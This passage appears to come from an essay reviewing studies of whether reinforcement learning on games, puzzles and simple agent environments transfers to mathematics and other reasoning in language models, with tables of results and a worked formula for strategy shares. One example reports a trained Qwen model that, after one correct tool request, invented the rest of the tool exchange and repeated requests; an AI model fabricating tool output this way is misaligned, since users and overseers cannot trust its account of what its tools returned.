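An earlier experiment, *Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025), trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that can interpret pictures on only two games. In a version of Snake with two rival snakes, the model had to name both the best and the worst next move. In the other game, it saw two pictures of an object and had to say whether the object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. After 36,000 examples of each game, its average score rose from 47.7 to 50.6 per cent on three tests of mathematics with diagrams, from 44.8 to 57.1 per cent on two geometry tests, and from 54.9 to 81.7 per cent on arithmetic about pictures of solid blocks.

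The content of the games mattered. Snake helped more with problems about coordinates, and the rotation game helped more with problems about angles and lengths. When Xie and colleagues rewarded randomly chosen moves in Snake, almost all the benefit disappeared, so the gains did not come from practice at writing long answers.

The model's Snake instructions also included reasoning tips by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, such as counting squares to find the nearest apple. Without the tips, Snake practice still greatly improved the arithmetic about blocks, but the average on the three mathematics tests rose only from 47.7 to 48.0 per cent. With the tips, it rose to 49.4. So most of the small gain in mathematics depended on tips from another model that had learned from human text.

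Logic puzzles have given similarly uneven results. In *LogicPuzzleRL*, Wong, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a model on seven kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku and riddles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Its average over seven mathematics tests rose from 44.5 to 48.2 per cent, but more than half of that increase came from one test, and the model got slightly worse on three others. On another test, which had only 30 problems, its score rose from 13.3 to 20 per cent because it solved six problems instead of four. Training on all seven puzzles gave a better average than training on any one of them, just as Xie and colleagues got a better average from two games than from either alone.

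The largest reported gain in hard mathematics comes from *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, May 2026). The study began with a seven-billion-parameter model that could not solve any of four kinds of grid puzzle. In the supervised stage, the model learned to reproduce correct worked solutions written by DeepSeek Reasoner, a stronger language model. It then practised the puzzles by reinforcement learning. Neither stage included any mathematics problems. The test was 100 olympiad-level mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each.

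| Training so far | Correct on an average attempt | Solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.5% | 16% |
| Supervised puzzle training | 2.7% | 23% |
| The same, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.8% | 29% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with a bonus for unusual solutions | 3.2% | 36% |

Even the best version of the model still got only about one attempt in thirty right on these problems, but the model could solve more than twice as many of them as before.

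Seven of the 20 points came from the supervised stage, in which the model learned from DeepSeek Reasoner, which had itself learned from human text. Maniparambil and colleagues divided the model's written reasoning into steps and labelled each by type. Before training, an attempt at an olympiad problem contained 2.8 steps on average, with almost no guessing or backtracking. After the supervised stage, it contained 19.6, including four checks and two tentative guesses. The model seems to have picked up DeepSeek Reasoner's way of working much more than it discovered how to reason from puzzles.

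Ordinary reinforcement learning then removed some of the habits the model had picked up. Calculation steps nearly doubled, but guesses fell by 70 per cent and backtracking by 80 per cent. Guessing and backtracking waste time once a solver can usually see the right approach to a puzzle, but they are badly needed on an olympiad problem where the first approach fails. A bonus for correct solutions that the model would have been unlikely to write before this stage restored some of the lost habits, and the share of problems solved rose by another seven percentage points. Maniparambil and colleagues describe any gain from their training as better search and checking with knowledge the model already had.

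### When practice does not carry over

An agent that practises in one simple world can also get worse elsewhere. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (March 2026), Xi, Guo and colleagues trained a pretrained model in one environment at a time and tested it in all five: an online shop, a search engine for answering questions, a crafting game, a simulated household and BabyAI, a small grid world. With practice, success in the household rose from 26.6 to 92.0 per cent, but average success in the environments where a model had not practised rose by only about 3 points.

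Practice with the search engine raised the model's success in the shop from 28.6 to 47.1 per cent, because the model had learned to write short queries instead of pasting in the whole request. Practice in BabyAI, the simplest-looking of the five, lowered it from 28.6 to 10.3 per cent. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues concluded that the model had come to rely on this list, which the shop did not provide.

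BabyAI practice did help in the crafting game, so a simple world can teach both useful and harmful habits. A developer can reduce the risk by mixing environments. When Xi and colleagues trained a model on all five environments, either together or one after another, it did well in all of them, but this does not show how well it would do in an environment it had not trained on.

Training on mathematics seemed at first to transfer more reliably. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems alone. When trained with reinforcement learning, the model also improved at programming, conversation and following instructions. A version trained to imitate worked solutions became much worse at following instructions.

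In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained the same Qwen model and one from Google's Gemma family on mathematics problems that Huan and colleagues had collected. They found that transfer depended on both the model and the task:

| Task | Qwen, before and after | Gemma, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 14.3% → 33.1% | 25.9% → 28.4% |
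| Programming | 29.4% → 35.3% | 30.5% → 30.8% |
| Planning | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
| Using software tools | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |
| Following instructions | 66.2% → 59.6% | 69.3% → 68.1% |

One tool-use problem was to get five facts about axolotls. Before training, Qwen made one correct request to the fact-finding tool and stopped. After training, it made the same request, but then invented the rest of the exchange and repeated the request several times, so its answer was marked wrong. The habit of continuing to work is useful in mathematics, but it caused an error here because the task was already finished.

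Cheng and colleagues trained on mathematics and code, not games, so their results do not directly contradict GlyphBench. But they used the same general method, and their results are a reason to expect that a set of games that helps one model may do little for another.

### Strategies that gain and lose ground

Cheng and colleagues explain these mixed results by separating a model's choice of strategy, such as searching through every case or simplifying the algebra first, from its execution of that strategy. In their account, practice mostly changes how often the model chooses each strategy it already has. A change on the practised problems spreads to other problems that the model represents in a similar way.

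For one practised problem, the formula for a strategy's share of the answers to a new problem is:

new share ∝ old share × (share on practised problem after training ÷ share on it before training)^c

The symbol ∝ means that the results need scaling so that the shares add up to 100 per cent. Each practised problem contributes its own factor. The number c is the overlap between the two problems. When c is 0, practice on one has no effect on the other, and when c is 1, the strategy gains or loses ground equally on both.

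Suppose the model uses a good strategy in 20 per cent of its answers to the practised problem, and that training raises this to 90 per cent. Every other strategy together falls from 80 to 10 per cent. Suppose the new problem also starts at 20 and 80 per cent, and that the overlap is 0.5. Raising a number to the power 0.5 means taking its square root, so:

- Good strategy: 0.2 × √(0.9 ÷ 0.2) = 0.424
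- All others: 0.8 × √(0.1 ÷ 0.8) = 0.283
- New share of the good strategy: 0.424 ÷ (0.424 + 0.283) = 0.60

The model now uses the strategy on the new problem 60 per cent of the time, although it never practised that problem. If the strategy works there, the model's score rises. If the new problem needs one of the other strategies, the model does worse, because the combined share of those strategies has fallen from 80 to 40 per cent. The same change in the model's choices counts as transfer or as forgetting, depending on what the new problem requires.

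The starting share also matters, since a strategy that begins at 1 per cent on the new problem would reach only about 6 per cent. Models that learned from different text will have different starting shares and overlaps, so the same practice can help Qwen and harm Gemma.

The account also explains a pattern in Cheng and colleagues' data. On problems from a 2024 competition, training raised Qwen's success rate per attempt from 15.7 to 33.5 per cent, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 90.0 to 83.3 per cent. Training had made the usual strategies more common, but some rare strategies needed to solve certain problems had become too rare to appear. On another task, where the model almost never succeeded at first, training raised the share of problems it solved at least once from 34 to 51 per cent.

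Practice may sometimes create new strategies. Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions before training and another 16 after it, and had a language model sort them by method. The trained model used an average of 2.66 methods per question, down from 3.24 before training. But 12.7 per cent of its answers used a method that did not appear in any of the starting model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 of the original answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, which finds an item in an ordered list by repeatedly halving the list.

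That figure is weaker evidence of invention than it sounds. If the starting model used a method 5 per cent of the time, the method would still be missing from 44 per cent of samples of 16 answers. Binary search is also a standard topic in introductory programming courses, so the model's training text must have included it. The theory cannot establish whether the model invented the method either, because it assumes a fixed set of strategies from the start. The data do show that practice can turn a method the model almost never used into one it uses most of the time.

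### Beyond the text

Even if practice mainly changes the balance among strategies, a pretrained model can do more than repeat what people have written. A proof with 50 steps and ten reasonable choices at each has 10⁵⁰ possible versions, and people have written down almost none of them. A model that chooses well at every step can reach a new proof using only kinds of steps it has seen many times.

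Models can now find answers that were not in the human text they learned from. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The conjecture remained unsettled for 80 years, until an internal OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026 and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

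The proof is strong evidence that a learner can go well beyond the knowledge it inherits, since the mathematicians who had failed to settle the question had inherited much the same mathematics as the model. But because the model started with that mathematics, the proof is no evidence that a learner can do without inherited knowledge.

The experiments with games fall on the same side of that distinction. If Cheng and colleagues are right, a game can be very simple and still be useful, because it only has to reward a method that the model already has. Snake contains no algebra, but it rewards looking ahead and checking a move before making it, and human text is full of examples of both. So a simple environment can broaden abilities that culture supplied. Maniparambil and colleagues needed about 632 hours on a single graphics processor, or the equivalent on several, to get from 16 to 36 per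 cent. Those hours exclude pretraining, so they show that games can supplement human text with little computation, but not how much computation it would take to replace that text.

These results therefore give little support to premise 4, which requires an environment that works without human data. They do weaken one objection to it, that games are too unlike serious problems for practice on games to help with those problems. The habits that carry over from mazes and puzzles to algebra are quite general, and an agent trained from scratch might in principle acquire them from the same games, but it would have to discover each habit before the reward could strengthen it.

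To test how much the benefit of the games depends on text, researchers could pretrain copies of one model on different amounts of human writing, have each practise the same hundred games, and measure the gain on the same reasoning problems. If the gain shrank towards zero with less text, the games would only be improving abilities the model had learned from reading, whereas a steady gain would mean that simple environments teach something themselves. None of these teams ran that comparison.
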